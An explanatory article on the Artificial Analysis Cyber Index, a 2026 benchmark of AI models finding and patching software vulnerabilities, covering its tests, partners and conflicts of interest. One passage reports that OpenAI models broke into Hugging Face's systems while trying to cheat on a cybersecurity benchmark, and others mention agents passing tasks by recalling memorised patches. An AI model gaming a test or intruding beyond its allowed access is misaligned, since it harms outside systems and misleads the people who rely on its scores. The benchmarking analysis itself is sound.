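# The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index and the Cyber Index Alliance

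## What did Artificial Analysis launch in September 2026?

On 25 September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which scores how well AI models find and fix vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit). It also launched the Cyber Index Alliance, a group of companies that advise on the index or supply tests for it. The initial members were Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel. Version 1 of the index combines three tests: CWE-Bench-AA, DeepsecBench-AA and CyberGym-E2E-AA. In each test, a model works through the source code of open-source software, much as a security engineer does when auditing an application.

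In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index Alliance*, Artificial Analysis (2026) aims the index at people choosing a model for security work, such as a head of security who wants to know which of a dozen models at very different prices will find the vulnerabilities in the company's own code. For these readers, the firm plots each score against the cost per task. It also marks "safety blocks", which are tasks left unfinished because the model or its provider's filter refused them.

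Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and publishes the results as leaderboards. Its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the methodology for that ranking, it commits to testing every model under identical conditions, giving clear instructions without worked examples, and disclosing its prompts and grading criteria. None of the Cyber Index's three tests counts towards the Intelligence Index, so a model could rank high on one and low on the other. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index, which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The threat-intelligence company GreyNoise has an unrelated "AI Cyber Index", which compares 46 models on tasks such as detecting attacks in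 network traffic and piecing together what an attacker did.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose that small firms around the world run the same open-source invoicing program on their own servers. A customer logs in and opens invoice 1042, on a page whose address ends in that number. The program checks that the customer is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them. This missing check is a vulnerability, because anyone with an account can change the number to 1043 and read someone else's invoice.

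Nothing crashes when this happens, and no error appears in a log. Fuzzing, a standard way to look for flaws, would therefore miss the invoice flaw. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, describes fuzzing as automated testing that feeds many inputs into a program to trigger crashes and memory errors. To find the invoice flaw, someone has to read the code or try the page and notice that something is missing.

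To test whether the flaw is real, an engineer opens two accounts, logs in with one, requests an invoice that belongs to the other, and receives it. Her request is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability is real. An exploit is a working attack that gains the attacker something, such as a script that counts up from 1 and downloads every invoice on the server. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same distinction in its analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. An attacker must find a weakness and then design an exploit for it, while a defender can stop much earlier, once she knows that the flaw is real and where it is.

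The repair, or patch, is a few lines of code that compare the invoice's owner with the logged-in user. The engineer may protect the web page but forget that the program also serves the invoice as a PDF from a different address. Or she may block too much, so that the firm's accountant, who is allowed to read all the invoices, can no longer open them. *CVE-Bench*, a small benchmark of 20 real flaws in Python projects, tests for both kinds of mistake. A patch must pass all the hidden security tests and the project's own regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.

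If the maintainers announce the flaw, it will normally receive a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of individual known vulnerabilities. The maker of the affected product or an outside security research group typically assigns the number. The register already includes flaws found by AI systems. In *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026*, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) described one of them, CVE-2026-49160, which lets an attacker take several kinds of web server out of service, including Microsoft's. Microsoft credits the discovery to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

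A CVE identifies one flaw in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts flaws by type, so many CVEs in unrelated programs can share one CWE type. The invoice flaw would fall under CWE-639, "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", because the visitor controls the number that selects the record. The OWASP Top 10, a periodically revised list of the ten main categories of risk in web applications, is coarser, and the invoice flaw belongs to its "broken access control" category. Collinear AI's CWE-bench is the source of one of the index's three tests. Its first 100 tasks covered 54 CWE types across all ten OWASP categories (Collinear AI, 2026).

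### From a flaw to a score

Someone can turn the invoice flaw into a test by saving a copy of the program from before the repair, hiding the answer, and giving the copy to an AI agent. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only comment on the lines a user pastes in, an agent can search the whole project for every place that serves an invoice, start the program, try a request, and revise its repair if the first attempt fails.

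The harness is the software that supplies those tools, along with the instructions and limits. For its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, which gives a model a tool for running code, at most 500 turns per task and no internet connection. Such choices can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported on a ranking by the consultancy Booz Allen that measured attack rather than defense, the Cyber Index's subject. Only Claude Mythos completed the task of breaking into a live network, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. A score of this kind therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a security team that runs the same model inside its own tools may see quite different results.

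A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a rule for grading them. One common rule is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on the first attempt. An index is a single score computed from the results of several benchmarks. Readers can use it to compare models without going through long tables, but two models with the same score may be good at different things.

Benchmark answers can also leak into training data. The invoicing program is open source, so once its maintainers have repaired it the patch is public, and AI developers train their models on public code. A model that has seen the patch may reproduce it without having worked anything out. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks and answers stay private. Collinear AI and Vercel both contributed held-out benchmarks to the Cyber Index, while CyberGym-E2E-AA comes from open academic work. Artificial Analysis has also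 moved its general ranking towards held-out material. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, 60% of the score rests on private test sets or held-out answers, a majority for the first time. However, outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for mistakes, and keeping tasks private gives less protection when the software itself is public. Collinear AI says that the codebases in its benchmark are already in the models' training data, and that it aims to keep only the particular task and its solution from them.

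### The defensive loop

Artificial Analysis organises the index around what it calls the defensive loop, in which a security team discovers vulnerabilities in a codebase, reproduces and validates them, and patches them without breaking what already works. In the invoicing program, that means noticing the missing check, making the request with two accounts, and adding an ownership check that still lets the accountant in. The middle step matters because a tool that reports a hundred suspected flaws leaves the team with a hundred things to investigate, and a PoC settles each case far faster than arguing about the code.

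Artificial Analysis gives the models the source code, which an internal team auditing its own product would also have, and does not require them to build a working exploit.

That second condition separates defence from attack, though not everyone would draw the line in the same place. Epoch AI's example of exploit development includes finding an input that corrupts memory precisely enough to crash a program, whereas the Cyber Index counts producing a crash as reproducing the flaw. An attacker may only want to crash a web server on demand, as CVE-2026-49160 illustrates. Defence and attack overlap even more in discovery, because a model that finds flaws in source code finds them for anyone who asks. A high score is therefore also some evidence of a model's offensive potential, even though the test doesn't include a request for an attack.

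In May 2025, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divided the work in a similar way, with Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks built from 40 flaws whose finders had received rewards from companies or projects. The Cyber Index also tests detection and patching, but replaces exploitation with reproduction. *BountyBench*'s results give a reason to measure defence separately, because a ranking by exploits would have misled anyone choosing an agent to patch flaws. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%, whereas agents that the researchers had assembled themselves did about equally well at both. *BountyBench* gave agents an already identified flaw to patch, while the Cyber Index's two patching tests require the agent to find the flaw as well, which is harder and closer to real security work.

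The three tests divide the loop as follows.

| Test | Source | What the agent must do | Discover | Reproduce | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI, a maker of agent tests and training data | Audit a real open-source project for a vulnerability in a described area of concern, then patch it without breaking legitimate behaviour (120 tasks) | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel, a web-hosting company | Search open-source application code for vulnerabilities; graders compare the findings with a list that experts verified | Yes | No | No |
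| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley | Find a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, produce an input that triggers it, and patch it (131 tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CyberGym-E2E-AA covers memory-safety flaws, which arise in languages such as C and C++ where the programmer is largely responsible for managing memory. A mistake can let the program read or write beyond the memory it has reserved, which often crashes it. The full academic benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E*, contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. Artificial Analysis used 131 of these vulnerabilities, one per project, so that no large project can dominate the result.

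As Artificial Analysis says, the three tests together cover every step of the loop, but unevenly. All three include discovery, two include patching, and only CyberGym-E2E-AA includes reproduction. Since that test deals only with memory errors, version 1 does not measure whether an agent can demonstrate a flaw like the one in the invoicing program, where the proof is a stranger's bill on the screen. The firm tags each test with the abilities it exercises so that such gaps stay visible, and it plans to add other kinds of security work, including incident response.

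### Why a defensive index in 2026

Artificial Analysis says the launch is a response to models getting better at security work, which lets attackers automate more of their work and run it at greater scale. It says security teams therefore need affordable tools that find and patch flaws first.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were already using it to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI (2026) then tracked what 21 notable organisations, most of them large software and hardware makers, published in the CVE register. In June they disclosed around 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity (a score of at least 7 out of 10), more than three times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement, which was about 490.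 In July they disclosed around 2,500, roughly five times the old record. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 2 July, had put the June ratio above 3.5, but later amendments to the register raised the earlier record from roughly 440 to about 490.

These figures count disclosures, and most of the flaws had presumably been in the code for some time. A rising count can therefore be good news, because it means software makers are finding and disclosing flaws. Epoch AI also cautions that part of the jump may come from more people looking, not just from better tools. But the published figures omit flaws that the finders have not yet disclosed, and Anthropic says its partner programme alone has found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Disclosures are still rising. Across all reporting organisations, Epoch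 AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 3,009 new CVEs of every severity for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026, although the totals are noisy because reporting habits differ widely.

Somebody has to deal with each of those entries. Microsoft's monthly update for June 2026 fixed nearly 200 security flaws, a record, and Krebs quotes a researcher at the security company Tenable who expects such volumes to become normal. When flaws become easier to find, repairing them becomes the limiting step, so a buyer has good reason to ask for a test that includes repair.

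In late July, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, described another, more ordinary problem with the benchmarks. Models had overtaken older exercises, such as staged hacking puzzles and the rediscovery of flaws that had already been fixed. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack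 testing, so Slater has an interest in making this claim, but Axios also cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years were becoming saturated in months.

Most of the replacements Axios listed measure offensive skills. Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had just released a benchmark of offensive tasks such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. Epoch AI also found that the cyber benchmarks it gathered for its analysis of Claude Mythos, about fifteen in all, mostly measured how well AI constructs exploits. Defensive tests did exist. Vals AI, which Axios counts among the developers of offensive benchmarks, has one in which agents must either trigger a vulnerability or patch it, and Collinear AI released CWE-bench three weeks before the Cyber Index appeared. But buyers had no single comparison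 that covered several such tests and included prices.

Slater wanted the next generation of tests to run in environments that resemble production systems, with longer attacks and a record of what they cost. The Cyber Index does record cost, but its tasks are still exercises on saved copies of source code. CyberGym-E2E-AA still consists of known flaws from public projects, close to the rediscovery exercises that Axios described models as outgrowing. It is more demanding than those exercises because the agent must find each flaw, trigger a crash and then write a working patch.

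## Who belongs to the Cyber Index Alliance, and how independent is the index?

The Alliance began with four companies. Collinear AI and Vercel each contributed a benchmark as a private held-out evaluation, while IBM and NVIDIA gave what Artificial Analysis calls "expert input on scope and methodology". Berkeley RDI, whose academic benchmark is the source of the third test, is not a partner, and neither are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the strongest models. At launch Artificial Analysis invited other organisations to get in touch about joining, but it does not appear to have announced any new members by early December 2026.

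Artificial Analysis describes the index as an "independent, like-for-like comparison" of models. That is a fair description of how the tests are run, since the firm runs them itself, but it is harder to defend for how they were written. Two of the three tests came from companies that sell products related to what the tests measure, and outsiders cannot see the tasks in either test.

### What the partners sell

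Collinear AI has the most direct conflict of interest, because its customers include companies whose models take the test. It builds evaluations, training data and reinforcement-learning environments for frontier models. In these environments, a model repeatedly attempts simulated tasks and learns from an automatic grader's scores. According to an AWS customer story, *Collinear streamlines model customization using Amazon SageMaker AI*, Collinear works with Amazon and with three of the world's top four AI labs, which the story does not name. Collinear's job advertisement *Research Scientist/ Research Engineer* says that labs use the company's simulations to find gaps in their agents' abilities, and that Collinear generates data to close them.

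A lab that does badly on CWE-Bench-AA could therefore buy training from Collinear, the company that wrote the questions. When Collinear launched the benchmark, its chief executive, Nazneen Rajani, said the company had built it to speed up progress and to show model builders what to work on next.

There is no sign that Collinear sells the benchmark's tasks, and doing so would ruin the benchmark. A likelier problem is that, if the same people build the test and the training environments, both may reflect the same ideas about what a realistic flaw looks like and what counts as a good repair. A model trained in those environments could then do better on the test than on a security team's own code. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, described the general problem in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast episode from January. He said that once everyone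 is watching a test, scores on it can rise without a matching rise in general ability, and the only remedy he saw was to keep building new tests.

Vercel's interest is weaker. Its open-source scanner, *deepsec*, sends coding agents through a codebase to look for vulnerabilities and then rechecks what they report. The company also runs AI Gateway, which gives customers access to many developers' models through one account. Ubl and Dodds (2026) sent every test run in *DeepsecBench* through that gateway and ended their announcement by urging readers to build a scanning programme with *deepsec* and AI Gateway.

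Vercel's chief technology officer wrote in *Everything hackable will get hacked* that the company has "no financial gain" from people using deepsec. This is plausible for the scanner alone, because anyone can run it on their own infrastructure with a model provider of their choice. The gateway does bring in money, though not much per scan. In *AI Gateway Pricing*, Vercel promises no markup on the models' list prices but charges for extras, such as 5% of the model cost for sending requests to a dedicated EU or US address. Ubl and Dodds put a full scan of a large production codebase at over $5,000 with the top-scoring OpenAI model, so the 5% charge would earn Vercel roughly $250 on such a scan. Presumably Vercel gains more from the customers that the benchmark attracts. It also sells access to competing developers' models, so it has little reason to want any particular one to win.

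IBM and NVIDIA have their own models to promote, IBM's Granite and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Vals AI ranks Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 47th on its test of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Both companies also have a stake in the idea that open models are good at defence. In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group with a confusingly similar name. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) counts more than 35 partners, including IBM, and describes a coalition that builds open models, harnesses and security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents a choice between defences "inside a few opaque systems" and defences built on open models.

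Advice on scope and methodology can affect a ranking, since a model may move up or down depending on which flaws are included, how prominently cost is shown, or how a refusal is counted. Nothing suggests that IBM or NVIDIA used its position to influence the ranking, but readers can't check this from a one-line description of each company's role. NVIDIA is also connected with Artificial Analysis outside this index. Artificial Analysis benchmarks the chips that AI models run on, which are NVIDIA's main business, and uses an NVIDIA test of tool use in another of its rankings, the Decision Index.

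### How Artificial Analysis earns its money

Hill-Smith told Latent Space that Artificial Analysis has two main groups of paying customers: enterprises that subscribe to its reports on choosing and deploying AI, and AI developers that pay for private benchmarking, which is separate from the public rankings. In a third-quarter report, the firm offered "leading AI labs and enterprises" subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On its services page, it also offers model labs "private benchmarking and launch support". Some of the companies it ranks are therefore very likely its customers.

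The founders respond to this conflict by saying that money does not affect the public results. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith said in the interview, and his co-founder George Cameron said that customers cannot pay for better results.

They also described a "mystery shopper" policy. Developers sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, which may differ from the one the public gets, so the firm repeats the tests through accounts that do not carry its name. It tells the labs that it does this, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot manipulate the results. The policy guards against cheating by model developers, but it cannot reveal a problem in a test that a partner wrote.

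The firm also has a financial link with one of those partners. Artificial Analysis names eight backers on its website, including Guillermo Rauch, and GIC's *Vercel closes Series F at $9.3B valuation to scale the AI Cloud* identifies him as Vercel's founder and chief executive. The head of a company that supplied one of the three tests is therefore also an investor in the firm that scores models on them. Artificial Analysis discloses his backing but not the amount, and it does not appear to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for such cases. Vercel has no obvious favourite among the models, so the link is more likely to have influenced the choice of DeepsecBench than the ranking of models on it.

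Another of the eight backers is Shawn Wang, known as swyx, who conducted the Latent Space interview with the founders. That interview is the fullest public account of how Artificial Analysis earns money and protects its independence. Wang asked about payment and special deals with labs, but he had a financial stake in the company.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There is a good case for keeping the tasks private. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) re-examined some strong results on a security benchmark, especially those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and found that cheating had inflated part of them. In some cases, the agents had recalled patches that the software's maintainers had already published.

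OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company that audits blockchain software, found a similar risk in EVMBench, OpenAI's public benchmark of 120 flaws in programs that run on blockchains. Most of the flaws came from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025, and the best-performing models had training data up to mid-2025 or later. EVMBench blocks web access during the test, but this doesn't prevent a model from using information about the flaws that it may have seen in training.

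OpenZeppelin could examine where the flaws in EVMBench came from because that benchmark is public. Outsiders can't do the same for DeepsecBench, since Vercel keeps the repository, the version, the files and the list of flaws secret. Ubl and Dodds argue that a model reciting memorised fixes would find nearly all of the 231 known flaws, yet the best run found only 71. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but some of the 71 could still have come from memory. The argument also doesn't show that the list of flaws is correct. If the people who judged the findings overlooked one kind of flaw, or accepted harmless code as dangerous, the scores would be wrong and no outsider could tell.

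The secrecy is also limited. The people who wrote the two private tests know the answers, and the companies being tested see part of the material. A proprietary model usually runs on its developer's servers or a cloud partner's, so the code and instructions have to be sent there, though the answer key does not. Some providers agree not to keep such data or train on it, and Vercel's AI Gateway has a setting that sends requests only to those providers.

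Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so a partner cannot choose settings that favor one model or repeat a disappointing run without disclosing it. As an example of what can happen when developers report their own scores, Hill-Smith said that Google wrote 32 worked examples for every topic of a general-knowledge test so that its Gemini 1.0 Ultra could beat GPT-4. The partners' own leaderboards also differ in ways that a buyer could easily miss. Collinear's launch results had Anthropic's Fable 5 in first place, whereas Vercel left the model out because it declined security work. A single operator can apply one rule to every test, but it cannot make a badly chosen task fair, and it may not notice that a lab has trained on very similar tasks.

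Unlike the two private tests, CyberGym-E2E-AA uses flaws that outsiders can study, but developers can also train on them. A model that did far better on this test than on the private ones would deserve closer scrutiny, though the gap alone would prove little because the tests differ in many other ways.

### What would let outsiders check

Artificial Analysis already uses other companies' private tests in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, and has opened some of its private material to inspection. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, supplies a secret set of coding tasks that counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of questions from which outsiders can judge their quality. It has calibrated the sample so that models perform about as well on it as on the private set. Artificial Analysis also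 uses 657 private office automation tasks from the software company Zapier. The code and research paper for that benchmark are public.

Publishing a sample would work well for CWE-bench, because it draws on many projects. Security engineers could then check whether the flaws are real and the grading is fair. Publishing a sample of DeepsecBench would be harder, because Vercel built it from a single codebase and even a few files would reveal which one. Vercel could instead publish a worked example from a second codebase, or release the whole test after retiring it.

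Reviewers could also examine the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a guide to making agent tests more rigorous. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang used it to overhaul their benchmark of attacks on web applications (unrelated to the small Python benchmark of the same name), revising its tasks and infrastructure to stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts. They were reviewing their own work, however, and the Cyber Index needs an outside reviewer. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the index or of its two private tests.

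Even a clean audit would leave some commercial questions that only the companies can answer. Collinear could say which of the ranked developers buy its training environments and whether those include security tasks. Artificial Analysis could say which of them pay for private benchmarking, and whether developers may keep the private tasks that reach their servers during testing. A buyer with enough time can compare models on their own code. AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* describes Optima, a tool for such comparisons that is also from Artificial Analysis.

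Artificial Analysis developed its Safety Index differently. It drew up a taxonomy of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, is another of the firm's backers. The partners helped decide which harms mattered most, and so influenced what the index covers. But the score does not depend on a partner's private answer key, because four of the five tests are public and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth itself. Developers can train on the four public tests, however, so the Safety Index lacks much of the protection that private tasks provide.

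## How does CWE-Bench-AA test finding and fixing a described weakness?

Of the index's two private tests, only CWE-Bench-AA includes repair. Artificial Analysis points the agent to an area of concern in a real open-source project, and the agent has to find a vulnerability there and patch it without breaking legitimate behaviour. The tasks come from CWE-bench, which Collinear AI launched on 2 September 2026 and revised two months later.

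CWE-Bench-AA is easy to confuse with CVE-Bench, a name that at least three other benchmarks share. One is the set of 20 Python flaws, and another is Zhu and colleagues' test of attacks on web applications. A third, which Wang, Liu and Xiao presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, measures how well agents repair flaws from the CVE register.

The difference between a CVE and a CWE matters because a particular CVE often has a published fix, whereas a CWE type can occur in any program. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, one of the CWE catalogue's original purposes was to provide a baseline for evaluating security tools. Collinear uses the catalogue this way, starting from types of weakness and placing them in open-source projects.

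### One task from start to finish

Collinear keeps its tasks secret, but the invoicing program can illustrate what one might look like. Suppose the agent receives the program's code and an instruction to examine how it controls access to billing documents. The agent isn't told about the number in the address, or the PDF version that a hasty engineer might forget.

The agent would probably search for all the code that returns an invoice, then read the checks that run before it. If it works carefully, it notices that the ownership check is missing. It may request another user's invoice to confirm the flaw, but the test gives no separate credit for reproducing one.

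The agent then has to choose where to put the repair. A check on the web page alone would leave the invoice accessible through the PDF. A check in the shared function that loads invoices from the database would protect both routes, but other parts of the program may also depend on that function. For instance, a nightly job that emails payment reminders has no logged-in user, so a careless ownership check would stop it from working. The agent has to find out what else uses the function before changing it, which is a large part of why repairs are difficult in an unfamiliar codebase.

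### No credit for part of a repair

An agent gets no credit for a partial fix, such as one that repairs the web page but not the PDF. Collinear AI reports that a repair received none when it closed some of the vulnerable routes through a program but missed another. The small Python *CVE-Bench* is equally strict, and its author writes that "a 90%-patched vulnerability is still a vulnerability." It adds its hidden tests to the project only after the agent has finished.

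The rule is harsh because an agent must get several things right in the same attempt. A hypothetical agent might find the flaw in 80% of tasks, close every vulnerable route in 75% of those, and avoid breaking anything in 80% of the tasks still remaining. It would score 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 48%. An agent that found only 48% of the flaws but repaired all of those perfectly would get the same score.

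The first agent would suit a security team with engineers who can review and finish its patches, since it usually looks in the right place, while the second would suit a team that already has another way of finding flaws. You can't tell the two agents apart from a single pass rate, and Collinear's launch announcement doesn't break the failures down by cause.

Endor Labs, which sells application-security tools, reports security and functionality separately for its own set of coding tasks. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (Endor Labs, November 2026) reports a functionality score almost 28 percentage points higher than the security score. An agent can write code that works but is insecure, so a benchmark that ran only a project's ordinary tests would greatly overrate such an agent.

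### The token-revocation task

Collinear has described one task in some detail. It concerns tokens, the strings of characters that a program issues when a user logs in. The browser or app sends the token with each later request so the user doesn't have to type a password every time. Revoking a token means making the program stop accepting it, for example after the user logs out or reports a stolen phone. If revocation fails, a thief who has copied the token can keep using the account.

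A program may have to revoke tokens when a user logs out, when a user changes a password, and when an administrator suspends an account. Each case is a separate path through the code, so a programmer can handle one correctly and forget another.

In Collinear AI's task, public documentation described some of the faulty paths, but the code also contained a newly introduced one. Three of four leading agents scored zero because they fixed the documented paths but missed the new one. Collinear AI concludes that they recognised the known version of the flaw but failed to work out how the same weakness appeared elsewhere in the code.

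That reading is plausible, but the agents may instead have stopped too early. An agent that finds and repairs two faulty paths may assume it has finished, whether or not it has seen the published fix. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet provide some support for this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They found that two leading models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths in recent, novel flaws, where a model has much less to remember.

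Collinear could separate the two explanations by running the task again with the documented paths already repaired. If agents then found the new path, the familiar ones probably misled them the first time. If they still missed it, the new path itself was hard to find. The zero is fair under either explanation because the patch would have left the program open to attack, but the explanation affects what a developer should do to improve the model.

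### Making a remembered fix insufficient

The token task shows how Collinear tries to stop models from passing through memorisation. A model may know both the program and the flaw from training, but an agent that reproduces the published patch fails because that patch doesn't cover the extra path.

Other testers check for memorized fixes after the model has been tested. Endor Labs, for example, removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions from its results because the model had recalled the project's own fix from training. Checking afterward lets testers use real flaws unchanged, but someone must then judge whether a solution resembles the published patch because the model remembered it or because there is only one sensible way to fix the flaw. Collinear's approach avoids many of these judgments.

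This approach also has drawbacks. If Collinear's engineers wrote the extra path themselves, as "newly introduced" suggests, it may differ from the mistakes that a project's own developers make over years of hurried changes. A model that remembers the original file well enough might also notice that a few lines don't belong there, and so find the flaw without understanding it. Three of four leading agents missed the new path, which suggests that spotting added lines from memory is not easy, at least in that task. But one example chosen by the benchmark's maker is weak evidence about the other 99.

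### The first results, and three sets of tasks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with its reasoning setting at maximum, led Collinear's first leaderboard with a pass@1 of 47%. Eighteen of the 100 tasks were not solved by any model.

Combining models could improve on these results. Fable 5 failed about 53 of the 100 tasks at the first attempt, but only 18 were never solved by any model, so roughly 35 of its failures were on tasks that some run solved. Some of those successes may have come from Fable 5 itself at another setting or on another attempt. A team that collected patches from several models and could always pick out a correct one would have solved 82 tasks. Picking out the correct patch is difficult in practice because a real security team has no hidden tests to consult.

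The 18 unsolved tasks are harder to interpret. They may contain the subtlest flaws, or some may be defective, for instance because the grader requires a change that no reasonable engineer would infer from the description. Nazneen Rajani, Collinear's chief executive, calls the tasks "hard but fair". A score for experienced human engineers would help show whether the unsolved tasks are fair, but Collinear's announcement doesn't include one.

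Collinear also plotted each model's pass rate against the average cost of a run. Three models were on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model had a higher pass rate at the same or lower average cost: Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all at high reasoning settings. Which of the three suits a team may depend on its budget and how often it scans code.

With only 100 tasks, small differences between models' scores mean little. If the tasks are a fair sample of the repairs that interest a buyer, the 95% margin of error for a score of 47% is about plus or minus ten percentage points. The benchmark averages fewer than two tasks for each of its 54 weakness types, so one lucky or unlucky run could make a model look strong or weak on an entire type. That is a reason for caution about Collinear AI's statement that performance varied across weakness types and exposed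 areas for improvement. The ten OWASP categories are a safer basis for comparison because they average ten tasks each.

The 47% comes from the September release, which Collinear labels "v0" in its chart. Artificial Analysis launched the Cyber Index three weeks later with a 120-task version that, like the first release, covered all ten categories of the 2025 OWASP Top 10. The 20 extra tasks bring the average to 12 per category and narrow the margin of error only slightly, to about nine points. They could also make the test easier or harder overall, so a model's score in the index may differ from its score on Collinear's leaderboard even if the model hasn't changed.

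Version 2 followed on 3 November. The subtitle of *CWE-bench v2*, which Gonzalez (2026) wrote with co-authors from Collinear and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, advertises "more coverage, quality, and transparency". The index's launch scores predate this release by more than five weeks, and Artificial Analysis does not appear to have announced a switch to it. If it did switch, it would have to rerun the older models, because scores on the old and new tasks would not be comparable.

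### What the area of concern gives away

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of hints in *BountyBench* by giving agents the detection tasks under three conditions. Agents get no hint in the hardest condition, the flaw's CWE type in the next, and both the type and a title in the easiest. For the invoicing program, an agent in the second condition would know to look for "authorization bypass through user-controlled key". In the easiest condition, it would also get a title such as "customers can open other customers' invoices", which would leave it little to discover.

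An area of concern is a different kind of hint. "Examine how the program controls access to billing documents" gives the agent a rough location but not the mistake to look for, although the subject rules out many possibilities. More specific wording helps more. "Examine the billing code" could cover thousands of lines, whereas "examine who can download invoice PDFs" nearly identifies the flaw. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't see how specific Collinear's descriptions are.

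A practical reason for giving the agent some direction is that real programs usually have more than one flaw, and a grader that recognises only one may reject good work. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the security researcher David Brumley pointed out that some of a program's flaws may be unknown even to the people who wrote the test. An agent that finds one of these flaws has done something valuable, but the flaw won't be in the answer key.

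Cognition met this problem when it evaluated a security tool built on its coding agent, Devin. Its answer key describes each flaw in one line, and a finding counts only if it identifies the same root cause in the same place. Devin's *Evaluating Security Swarm* gives the example of facil.io, a web server framework in which a stray letter "i" can send the code that reads JSON data into an endless loop. Agents opened the right file and reported other real defects in it but missed this one, so the runs earned no credit for the target. Cognition accepts this strictness because it keeps results comparable between runs.

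Describing the area makes such mismatches less likely, because it steers the agent away from flaws elsewhere in the project, but it can't prevent them entirely. If the billing code also let customers change their own discounts, an agent might fix that flaw, miss the exposed invoices and fail the task, even though it had made the program safer.

Testing in this direction leaves out much of the work of an audit. An engineer who inherits a large application first has to decide which parts deserve attention, and may spend days on code that turns out to be sound. In CWE-Bench-AA somebody has already made that decision, so the agent can assume there is a flaw to find and never has to report that an area is safe. An agent that sees a vulnerability in every file would waste a real team's time, but in this test its false alarms count against it only if it breaks working code or spends more money.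 Collinear could test for this by adding areas that contain no known flaw and failing any agent that makes a harmful or needless change.

The CWE-Bench-AA result is closest to the work that follows a first warning. For example, a customer reports seeing a stranger's invoice, or a scanner flags the login code, and an engineer has to find the cause and fix it. A buyer who already has a steady supply of such warnings can mostly rely on the score as it stands, but a buyer who wants a model to produce them needs a test in which the model searches for weaknesses without being given a description.

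## How does DeepsecBench-AA score a search for vulnerabilities?

DeepsecBench-AA gives a model application code with no description of what might be wrong, and the model reports the vulnerabilities it finds. Vercel released the original test, DeepsecBench, on 27 July 2026.

Ubl and Dodds took an open-source codebase as it stood just before a large batch of security fixes and chose 50 of its entry-point files. An entry point is a place where outside data reaches a program. In the invoicing program, the code that answers a request for invoice 1042 would be one, and the code that serves the PDF would be another. By choosing the files, Ubl and Dodds did part of the auditor's job, but the model still has to find which files contain flaws and what kind.

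The answer key, which Vercel calls the golden set, holds 231 findings that human reviewers judged. When a model reports a problem that isn't on the list, a separate AI model classifies it as real or false. Vercel runs the test three times and publishes the median.

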